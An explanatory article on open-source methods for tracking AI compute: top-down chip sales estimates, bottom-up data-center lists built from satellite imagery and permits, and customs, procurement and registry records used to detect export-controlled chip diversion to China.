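# Open-source intelligence methods for tracking AI compute and AI programs

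## What open-source tracking of AI compute measures

Open-source tracking of AI compute means estimating, from information anyone may lawfully obtain, how much computing power for artificial intelligence exists, where it is and who controls it. "Compute" here means the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. No public register of these chips exists, and companies rarely disclose how many they buy. AI governance researchers, who study how states and companies should manage AI, therefore rely on indirect evidence such as satellite images, building permits, customs records and company accounts. Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes free datasets on AI chips, their owners and the data centers that house them.

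Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is the collection and analysis of legally available public or purchasable information to answer a specific question. Its sources include commercial satellite photographs and county permit files. States gather classified intelligence secretly, through intercepted messages, agents or their own satellites. A leak is an unauthorized disclosure. Analysts can cite the resulting newspaper story, but they usually cannot check the document behind it. Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to give information to a regulator, and often only the regulator sees it. Mandatory reporting can overlap with OSINT, because authorities publish some reports, such as stock-market filings and air-quality permits. The study of compute relies heavily on both.

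Export controls are one reason to track AI compute. U.S. licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 chip requires applicants to show that exports to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to U.S. customers. Testing that condition requires an estimate of global supply. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how to convert a number of chips into the memory, packaging and silicon wafers they use, which makes it possible to compare an export volume with global supply.

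Forecasters need only a trend line. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace holds, a site with ten times the current record capacity is about two years away.

The case for using open-source tracking in international agreements is still mostly hypothetical. If two governments promised to declare every AI data center above a certain size, neither could find omissions just by reading the other's declaration. With an outside list of sites, each could check the declaration and would have grounds to ask about any site that was missing.

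### Five claims about one site

A headline such as "company X has 100,000 chips in Texas" can combine five claims, and the evidence for one may provide no support for the next.

| Claim | Public trace | Inference it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A site exists | Images of cooling units, backup generators and a substation; permits; local news | The building is an AI data center and not a warehouse or factory |
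| It has a certain capacity | Number and type of cooling units; generator ratings in permits; company statements | Equipment indicates power, and power indicates a number of chips of a likely type |
| A company owns the chips | Chip sellers' earnings statements; buyers' capital spending; analysts' estimates | A share of the seller's revenue corresponds to a share of the chips |
| A company uses the chips | Cloud contracts; announcements; statements about total power | The supplier has delivered the capacity, and no other customer shares it |
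| The chips serve a particular AI program | Model training reports; statements that tie a site to a model | The statement covers the whole site and is still true |

Colossus 1, which took the size record in September 2024, shows that an AI system's owner and user can be different companies. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it, but Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as its owner and Anthropic, a competing developer, as its user. An analyst who knew only that xAI had launched it might reasonably have assigned all of its compute to xAI's own models. Remote access makes this separation between owner and user common. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study behind one of the datasets below, warns that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many systems are available through the cloud.

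Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns ownership of chips informally, without strict legal criteria, and some data centers belong partly to outside investors. The dataset counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that rents them out, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use, barely appear in it.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced a separate set of estimates in September 2026, covering the capacity that five leading developers use. The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's power figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives a hypothetical year in which OpenAI adds 100 megawatts while Nvidia sells equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip. The method assigns 60 megawatts to the first and 40 to the second, which comes to 40,000 of each. Its weak point is the assumption that OpenAI buys the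 same mix of chips as everyone else.

The fifth claim is the hardest to verify because Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, its search and advertising products, and outside cloud customers. Google does not publish the split, and satellite images cannot show it. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half.

### The units

AI chips are processors built to do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Nvidia's are called GPUs, Google's are TPUs, Amazon's main line is Trainium and Huawei's is Ascend. A simple chip count is misleading because a new chip may do several times as much work as an old one.

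Researchers convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a set of chips in peak 8-bit operations per second. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In the example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. The unit compares theoretical performance and doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, which also affect real output.

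The second unit is IT power, the electrical power available to a data center's computing equipment, excluding cooling and other facility loads. It matters because observers can estimate power from outside the site, where they cannot see the chips.

### Counting from the top down

One way to count the world's AI compute is to start with chip sellers' financial accounts. Nvidia is the biggest seller and discloses the most. Epoch AI uses the following method for Nvidia's chips.

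1. Take Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue and keep the part labelled "Compute", usually 80–85% of it. The rest is networking equipment. Subtract a few percent for software and cloud services.
2. Divide the remainder among chip models, mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors about the sales mix.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its price. Nvidia publishes no price list, so the prices are ranges drawn from press reports and analysts.
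4. Multiply the number of chips by each model's H100e rating.

The group runs the calculation many times with values drawn from the ranges, then reports the median and a 90% interval, the range it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Most of these intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median.

In the quarter that ended in January 2026, for example, Nvidia's data-center revenue was $62.3 billion, according to the website The Machine Behind AI. If 82% of that was Compute, some $50 billion of hardware remains after the small deduction. If the mix was the same as in the previous quarter, two-thirds of the money went to the B300 chip and one-third to the older B200, ignoring earlier models. At the midpoints of the price ranges, about $43,000 and $37,000, that is roughly 770,000 B300s and 450,000 B200s, or 1.2 million chips. In the usual server racks, each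 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the quarter's total is 3 million H100e. Prices elsewhere in those ranges could by themselves put the total between 2.7 and 3.5 million.

This simplified calculation gives a result close to the published figure. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart that appears to use Epoch AI's data, puts Nvidia at 2.96 million H100 equivalents for the last calendar quarter of 2025, a period that starts and ends a month earlier than the one used here. Google was second with 976,000.

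Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on the method when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips (mainly the B200 and B300) outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's changelog records that, after fixing a bug, the analysts raised their price assumptions because the corrected count exceeded Nvidia's number. Blackwell is the fairer test, and that estimate was 15% low. The two errors partly cancel when measured in H100e, leaving the total about 7% low.

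Other makers disclose less, and the estimates for them are less certain. For Google's TPUs, the analysts start from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and divide by a price estimated from production costs. For Huawei, they combine outside analysts' figures. Their revisions indicate how large the errors may be. In January 2026 they raised their estimate of TPU compute by 36% while barely changing the number of chips, because they now thought Google had moved to newer models sooner. In March they cut their count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after switching to figures that Amazon had disclosed.

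### From chips to owners

Chip Owners divides these totals among buyers. Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-center revenue comes from "hyperscalers", the largest cloud and internet companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that share among the five, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. After this comparison, it raised its estimate of Meta's share for 2025 from 11% to about 13%. At 11%, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI, which seemed unlikely.

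For the January 2026 quarter, Nvidia put the hyperscalers' share at "slightly over 50%", and the analysts scaled all five companies' shares down to total 53%. Applied to the 1.2 million chips above, that gives the five about 650,000 chips, with perhaps 230,000 of them going to Microsoft. The actual model adds a small correction because big buyers pay less per chip. The split also goes out of date quickly. Chen (2026) reported in *Chart* that by August 2026 Nvidia's hyperscale revenue had doubled in a year but was still growing more slowly than the other half of its data-center business.

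Nvidia's sales understate the hyperscalers' share of AI compute, because Google and Amazon also have their own chips. Across all chip types, the five hyperscalers own about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, up from around 60% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google holds around a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three-quarters of Google's holding to TPUs. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips, for which the evidence comes mainly from indictments and journalism.

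Epoch AI estimated that makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running, assuming chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Josh You reported in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Google's supplier shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts the latest annual growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold. Extrapolating from 20 million at that rate gives roughly 50 million H100e sold by the end of 2026.

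### Counting from the bottom up

Revenue figures show how much compute exists but give no addresses. For those, researchers build lists of individual sites.

The GPU Clusters dataset was an early large attempt to catalog GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips on one continuous campus. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the compilers searched the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and used the language model GPT-4o to extract the names of systems from the results. They added entries from existing supercomputer lists and chip-rental marketplaces, then looked up each system's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand.

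A cluster qualified if its theoretical performance was at least 1% of that of the largest known cluster on the day it began operating. A moving threshold suits a field in which one of the largest clusters of 2019 would be minor by 2024. For systems after 2024, the compilers fixed the threshold at 1,000 H100s, 1% of the leading cluster at the end of that year.

The resulting list of more than 500 systems covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025. Coverage, the share of all existing AI compute that a dataset includes, varied widely by company and chip type. The compilers estimated that the list included 43% of Meta's compute, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's cloud division's and none of Apple's. By chip type, it included 20–37% of H100s, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China.

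Epoch AI nevertheless believes the overall distribution "remains broadly representative". That is hard to reconcile with those gaps, at least for comparisons between companies or countries. A ranking of owners based on this list would partly reflect how much they disclose. Epoch AI publishes the Chinese entries only in anonymised form, and economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) sensibly treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds when they charted the data.

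Epoch AI has since marked the dataset as deprecated and directs readers to its data-center database, which adds satellite images and permits to the written sources. The database's coverage was about 15% in November 2025. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 27% for July 2026. By December 3, 2026, coverage had reached 46%, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

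That interval is wide because coverage is one estimate divided by another. The numerator is the compute at the listed sites, which the analysts often infer from cooling equipment, and the denominator is the world total from Chip Sales. An error in the sales model changes the coverage figure even if every site estimate is correct. For example, sites holding 5 million H100e cover half of a world stock of 10 million but only a third of a stock of 15 million. As designed, the database also cannot reach full coverage, because it mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, while the sales count for Nvidia goes back to 2022.

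The two counts are also not fully independent. When the analysts know a site's power but not its chips, they look up in Chip Owners what the company was buying at the time. The xAI figure in Chip Owners, in turn, comes from the data-center database. The sales total also used to include a Trainium2 estimate inferred from Amazon's data-center deployments, which was nearly 80% higher than the estimate that replaced it. Agreement between the two methods is most convincing for companies where neither count relies on data from the other.

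The database still mostly covers the United States. Researchers have compiled a separate dataset of 775 data-center projects outside the country to study who operates them. An operator may run a building whose chips belong to one company and train models for another, so the dataset helps show who controls the facilities but doesn't measure how much AI compute they contain.

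## Estimating a data center's capacity from imagery and permits

Before researchers can include a site in a bottom-up count, they have to find it and estimate how many chips it can run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group does this for its data-center database. The researchers start from company announcements, news stories, social-media posts and other people's lists, which often give no location more exact than a county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the area and found a large stretch of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites while searching for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio. When images don't settle the location, they use AI tools to search for documents such as permits, which often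 give a more precise address.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

Data centers and warehouses both look like large, flat-roofed boxes from above. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation.

Modern AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling machinery usually extends onto the roof or the ground beside the building, where it appears as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators, mostly diesel, look like plain rectangles in a row along the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks. The substation, which connects the site to the electrical grid, usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth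 with Satellite Imagery*.

These signs vary by country and company. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates often sit inside buildings, and a substation next to a data center may serve a neighbouring factory. One of Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, but these buildings have no obvious external fans, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them.

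### What free and paid images show

Resolution, the ground distance covered by one pixel, determines how much detail an analyst can see. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at 10 metres. A large cooling-tower fan, 5.5 metres across, is about half as wide as one pixel in these images. In a commercial image at 30 centimetres, the same fan is about 18 pixels wide.

Analysts can use free images to date construction, since they show when builders clear the land, put up walls and add a roof. Estimating capacity usually requires paid images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better, in which analysts can identify the type of cooling and count the fans on each cooling unit. The Federation of American Scientists considers 50 centimetres enough for most other features. It puts commercial prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and says a recent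 high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Google Earth has sharp images for free, but users can't choose the date.

Few high-resolution images are available, which limits how precisely analysts can date a data center's opening. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, its record of a Google site in Nebraska, lists five for a project that broke ground in 2021. Epoch AI estimated that the first building opened in April 2024 because by then its roof had been complete for six months and the equipment around it had looked finished for five.

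### What permits add

Backup generators pollute when they run, so a U.S. data center normally needs an air-quality permit. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Fifty 3-megawatt (MW) generators, for example, would suggest a peak demand of about 150 MW if the company intended them to carry the site's full load. Companies often intend this, but Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI sites.

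Permit applications can also contain blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings, which imagery cannot show before construction starts. Building filings can give construction dates. At Stargate Abilene, the Texas site where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, a state filing gave the expected completion date for the second building's data halls. Tax agreements are another source, and Epoch AI cites one between a local authority and the developer Crusoe for its Goodnight data center.

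All these documents describe plans, which companies sometimes change. U.S. local governments typically put many permits online, but practice varies, and researchers find none for some data centers. An image of installed cooling equipment is better evidence of what a site can run today, although it gives a less exact estimate.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI fitted its cooling model to the specifications of hundreds of products. The model predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. The remaining steps are arithmetic:

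- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE
- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
- H100e = number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 quadrillion

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is total facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others unless it has better information. Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. The last divisor is the performance of one H100. The figure in Nvidia's data sheet is twice as high because it includes the speedup from sparsity, a shortcut that most AI work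 doesn't use.

A building in Omaha provides a check on the first step. It has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and the model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, one cooling-tower ton corresponds to 3 gallons per minute and removes 4,396 watts of heat. The listed flow is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

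The match is little help in estimating the computing capacity inside. Epoch AI lists 79 MW of IT power for each Omaha building, far less than 210.5 MW divided by a modest overhead. Cooling capacity can evidently far exceed what the chips need.

A hypothetical building with 100 MW of IT power and chips that draw 1,200 watts each illustrates the later steps. With Epoch AI's combined server and IT overhead of 1.74, each chip accounts for 2,088 watts, so the building holds about 48,000 chips. If each chip performs 2.5 times as many operations as an H100, the total is about 120,000 H100e. The whole facility would need 120 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 140 MW at 1.4. These results are close to a real case, since Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the first building there 103 MW, about 50,000 chips and 127,000 H100e.

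The choice of chip affects computing capacity as much as the power does. Omaha's first three buildings have the same estimated IT power, but Epoch AI estimates 40,000 H100e for the first, 48,000 for the second and 111,000 for the third because it assumes that later buildings received newer TPUs. That assumption comes from the ownership estimates described earlier and can't be confirmed from photographs.

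When a company discloses its chip count, the researchers can estimate power from it by multiplying the count by server power per chip and by an IT overhead of 1.14. They trust this result more than one based on fans, though even a disclosed count can be ambiguous. Nvidia's "GB200" is a package of two B200 chips, but people in the industry who say "50,000 GB200s" usually mean 50,000 individual chips. Taking the name literally would double the estimate.

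### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. In other cases, it compared the model's predictions with other reference values, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, and the predictions were 77% to 118% of those values. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 100 MW is a range of about 71 to 140 MW.

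These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. According to a footnote, the largest error was originally bigger, and the researchers tuned the model, partly on the reference data. The 77–118% range therefore shows how well the model fits cases they had already seen. An independent test would record predictions for new sites before the companies disclosed anything. Based on product specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, although Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice.

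Epoch AI based its estimate of total facility power at Abilene on six sources, some direct reports of capacity and others its own cooling and chip models. These ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Oracle has since said that the six buildings it had delivered by September 2026 represent 618 MW, or 103 MW each. That equals the IT power per building that Crusoe had reported earlier, so it supports Crusoe's figure more than it tests the fan count.

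Capacity estimates can be badly wrong when analysts misread an image. Researchers studying Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin mistook the cooling equipment on one building for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW), about ten times the figure for an Abilene building. They rejected the estimate as unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. A smaller error, such as a 50% overestimate, might have gone unnoticed.

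Timing is a separate source of error. Two more Abilene buildings looked complete in an image from March 24, 2026, but on April 22 Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, the amount the first two buildings supply. Epoch AI dated the new pair's opening to late May. It had no announcement for the last two buildings, but noted that Building 8 in March looked roughly the way Building 3 had the previous September. Assuming that Building 3 opened in April, seven months later, it added seven months to March 24 and arrived at early November. Its own late-May date for Building 3 would make the gap eight months. A quarter of the 824 MW now listed for Abilene depends on this comparison.

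### Checking what companies say

The Federation of American Scientists' study compares images of two sites with corporate statements about them. Its author also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study isn't an outside audit of the method.

The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports the claim, showing the site's perimeter and disturbed earth. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and in late August part of the main building still had no steel. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, so the images are better evidence that the project was behind than that the company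 lied. Khazna's schedule also suggests a delay, since the company first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of an "initial project phase" to December 2026.

The second site is Colossus 1 in Memphis, where xAI installed gas turbines to avoid waiting for grid power. According to the study, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and then clearly violated them, since aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Local records support the count of 35 turbines but not the study's account of the permits.

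In August 2024 the Shelby County Health Department had no permit applications for the address, according to its reply to a records request. The reply appears in *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, a letter from local campaigners and their lawyers (Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues, 2024). They counted at least 18 turbines in subscription satellite images and identified four as 16 MW machines from what they could see at the property line. For the other 14, they used a press report of 2.5 MW each, which they could not confirm. The total is about 100 MW.

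Wittenberg (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* that xAI first applied for permits the following winter. The application covered 15 permanent turbines, and the county approved it on July 2, 2025. An image from the previous day showed at least 24 turbines on the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The Memphis Flyer reported that the health department told the law center the temporary turbines had no bearing on the application.

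In April 2025, xAI had no permit for its turbines, so it had not exceeded a permitted limit of 15. The dispute was over whether temporary turbines needed a permit. The company argued that they did not, and the health department agreed, according to E&E News' *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*. The federal Environmental Protection Agency later wrote that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources, and the NAACP welcomed this as confirmation that xAI's turbines needed permits. By October 2025, satellite images showed 12 turbines, within the limit of 15.

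Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) found that xAI had installed 59 turbines for its second site, Colossus 2, without federal clean-air permits. The finding came from messages between xAI and regulators. Imagery could have shown how many turbines there were, but not whether they had permits.

### Are the new data centers late?

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that almost 40% of U.S. data-center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. The figure came from SynMax, a company that sells satellite analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* lists projects involving Microsoft and OpenAI among those likely to miss their dates by more than three months,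 though the companies denied any delay.

SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* estimates a data center's completion date from when land clearing begins, when the first structure appears, and how long earlier projects took to build. At one building due on June 30, 2026, clearing began in September 2025 and the first structures appeared in March 2026. SynMax's median estimate for its opening was April 2027. By contrast, its estimate for another building was more than seven months earlier than the official date.

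Analysts can still read the same site differently. Oracle is developing another site for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. According to index.vn's summary of the Financial Times report, SynMax saw clear development at only one of the six planned buildings there in early April and expected the first handover no earlier than December 2027. The site's developer had promised it for the second half of 2026. Epoch AI recorded steel framing on three buildings by April 14, with roofing under way on one.

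A Bloomberg article claimed that half of the U.S. data center capacity planned for 2026 would be delayed or never open. It used data from the research firm Sightline Climate, which counted about 12 GW due in 2026 but only 5 GW under construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival tracking service, responded in June with *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They wrote that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves, and argued that most of the "delayed" capacity came from speculative announcements that were never going to open in 2026. Their own forecast for the largest cloud companies' self-built capacity had changed by about 1% in six months.

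This objection is strong against the Bloomberg figure but weaker against SynMax's, which counts projects. Many small projects can run late without much effect on total capacity. Both firms also profit when clients believe public schedules are unreliable and pay for better ones.

The record since April is mixed. SynMax expected Abilene to meet its 2026 schedule, and Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by September. But in July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) again reported that as much as half the year's capacity could be late. By the end of September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) described developers turning to technologies they had once considered too unwieldy.

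SemiAnalysis accepts that some delays are real, and its examples show why it helps to combine images with documents. The cloud company Nebius had expected a New Jersey site to reach 100 MW by the end of 2025, but a December image showed workers still installing the chillers for the second 25 MW. Even installed chillers may be idle, as SynMax found when a thermal drone survey at the site showed them cold.

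Filings revealed the obstacle at an Oracle site in New Mexico. The developer had split its gas plant into two parts and requested an emissions cap for each of just under 250 tons a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State regulators calculated that one part could emit up to 521 tons. The developer switched to fuel cells, but these still needed gas from a new pipeline, and the state refused to let the pipeline cross public land. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power to 2029 while Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027. SynMax's method, which doesn't use permits, could have shown only that there was little activity at the site.

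## Tracing chips through trade, procurement and ownership records

Images and permits can show how many chips a building could run, but not how the chips got there. Their route matters most for China, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips there since October 2022. Researchers use customs records, procurement notices and company registries to look for diversion, the movement of export-controlled chips out of their declared supply chain to an unauthorised buyer or country.

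### What each record contains

A customs record describes one shipment, using details that importers and exporters declare to customs authorities. Companies such as ImportGenius sell access to the data. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reproduces a record from June 27, 2024, for servers that Aivres, a California company, sent to Speedmatrix in Malaysia. It lists both companies' addresses, the ports, the mode of transport, a tariff code and a value of $25,416,423. The tariff code covers a broad class of computer equipment, so only the product description shows that the servers contained H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China before the U.S. restricted the H800 as well.

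The printed record doesn't give the total number of chips, so an analyst has to infer it from the shipment's value. Two H100 cases in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) work out at $25,000 per chip, and at that price the shipment held about 1,000 chips. Nvidia isn't listed as the exporter because it sells most of its data-center GPUs through server makers, distributors and other partners, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains.

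A procurement notice is a tender or a contract award. Chinese government bodies and public universities publish both. A tender describes what an institution intends to buy. Evidence that it agreed to a contract comes from the award, which usually names the supplier and the price.

Governments also keep company registries, which typically list directors, shareholders and a registered address. Firms such as WireScreen and Sayari compile these records from multiple countries and sell access to them. A registry entry can show who legally owned a company on a given date, but the legal owner may not be the person who controls it or pays for its purchases.

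None of these records follows a chip all the way from order to use.

| Stage | Typical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to buy | Investment approval; tender | Whether anyone will supply the chips |
| Purchase | Contract award; seller's accounts | Whether the seller delivers, and where |
| Shipment | Export record | Whether the goods reach the declared destination |
| Arrival | Import record; inspection | Whether the chips stay there |
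| Use | Inspection of running servers; cloud contracts | Who uses them remotely, and for what |

Confusing where revenue is recorded with where products are delivered can produce large errors. Nvidia attributed about 22% of one quarter's revenue to Singapore, but Singapore said that less than 1% of Nvidia's sales involved products physically delivered there, according to TrendForce. Treating that revenue as a measure of deliveries to Singapore would overstate them more than 20-fold.

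A jump in national trade statistics suggests where to look, but the totals don't identify the importers. For example, Taiwanese data put GPU shipments to Malaysia at nearly $3 billion in April 2025, more than twice the total for all of 2023, according to a post that Nenni shared in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*.

### Chips in Chinese procurement notices

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents for a New York Times investigation in August 2024. It identified 12 state-affiliated organisations in China that were buying restricted Nvidia chips. It also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers containing such chips from Taiwan and had sent similar equipment to Beijing.

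Using the same kinds of sources, C4ADS (2026) reported in September 2026 that Chinese universities and research institutions had procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data also showed 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

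Both figures are minimums. The procurement search covered about six months, and C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named. Suppliers had bundled the 56 chips into multimillion-dollar contracts, so a search of contract titles alone could easily miss them. Purchases by private companies may never produce a public notice.

The counts are also very small. The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each, and at that price the 50 shipments would contain roughly 450 more. The Speedmatrix shipment of June 2024 was worth almost twice as much as all 50 together. C4ADS's work is good evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, and by which routes, but it can't be used to estimate the total.

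Procurement notices can reveal AI programs as well as chips, because they show which institutions are building computing capacity. Some of the buyers C4ADS found in 2024 were already on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernization. Exporting U.S. technology to an organisation on that list requires a licence. Most of the buyers in the 2026 study had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. These ties don't prove that the chips serve a military program, since a university with defence contracts also does civilian research. A notice that describes the intended task is better evidence of the chips' purpose than one that lists only a server.

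Tenders need more caution than awards. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in western China. It used investment approvals and tender documents, according to AleksandarK's *China Plans to Deploy 115,000 NVIDIA AI GPUs Across 36 Data Centers*. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* puts most of the sites in Xinjiang and Qinghai, but the two articles disagree on the number of sites.

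RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* recounts that U.S. officials thought only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Bloomberg's sources doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000. Nvidia objected that asking for restricted GPUs online is not the same as building a working data center. The sources' doubts look weaker now that U.S. prosecutors have alleged a single scheme involving $2.5 billion of technology. Nvidia's objection still holds, though, because the approvals and tenders showed what companies hoped to install. Adding 115,000 chips to China's total on that basis would include chips that companies may never have obtained.

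### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing, shows both how much investigators can learn by combining these records and the limits of the records. It began as the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company whose owners include the central government and several local governments. In 2023, 7Road sold the business to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. That November, a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, bought it, and four days later Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025).

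Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. New York Times reporters could not establish where the money came from. They traced the shell company's address to an accounting firm, where employees didn't know how to reach the company's owner. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was registered at a dilapidated storefront with a construction company's sign outside.

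The purchases would have been illegal if Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary. Nvidia said its own review had found no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS concluded only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. The registries support Nvidia on legal ownership but don't establish who controls the company.

Trade records show more than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix in the year to June 2025, worth nearly $2 billion. Most came from Aivres, which WireScreen identifies as the U.S. subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. As a California company, Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely.

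In December 2025 Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with its inventory. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showed at least 136,000 GPUs imported since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

Smuggling could explain the gap, but some chips may have been in storage. Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had inspected separate warehouses, though it declined to say whether the chips there matched the number missing. Another batch had arrived only the previous month, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), and might not yet have been installed. But most of the newer Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months earlier. The two counts may also cover different dates, and converting server counts into chip counts could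 have introduced errors.

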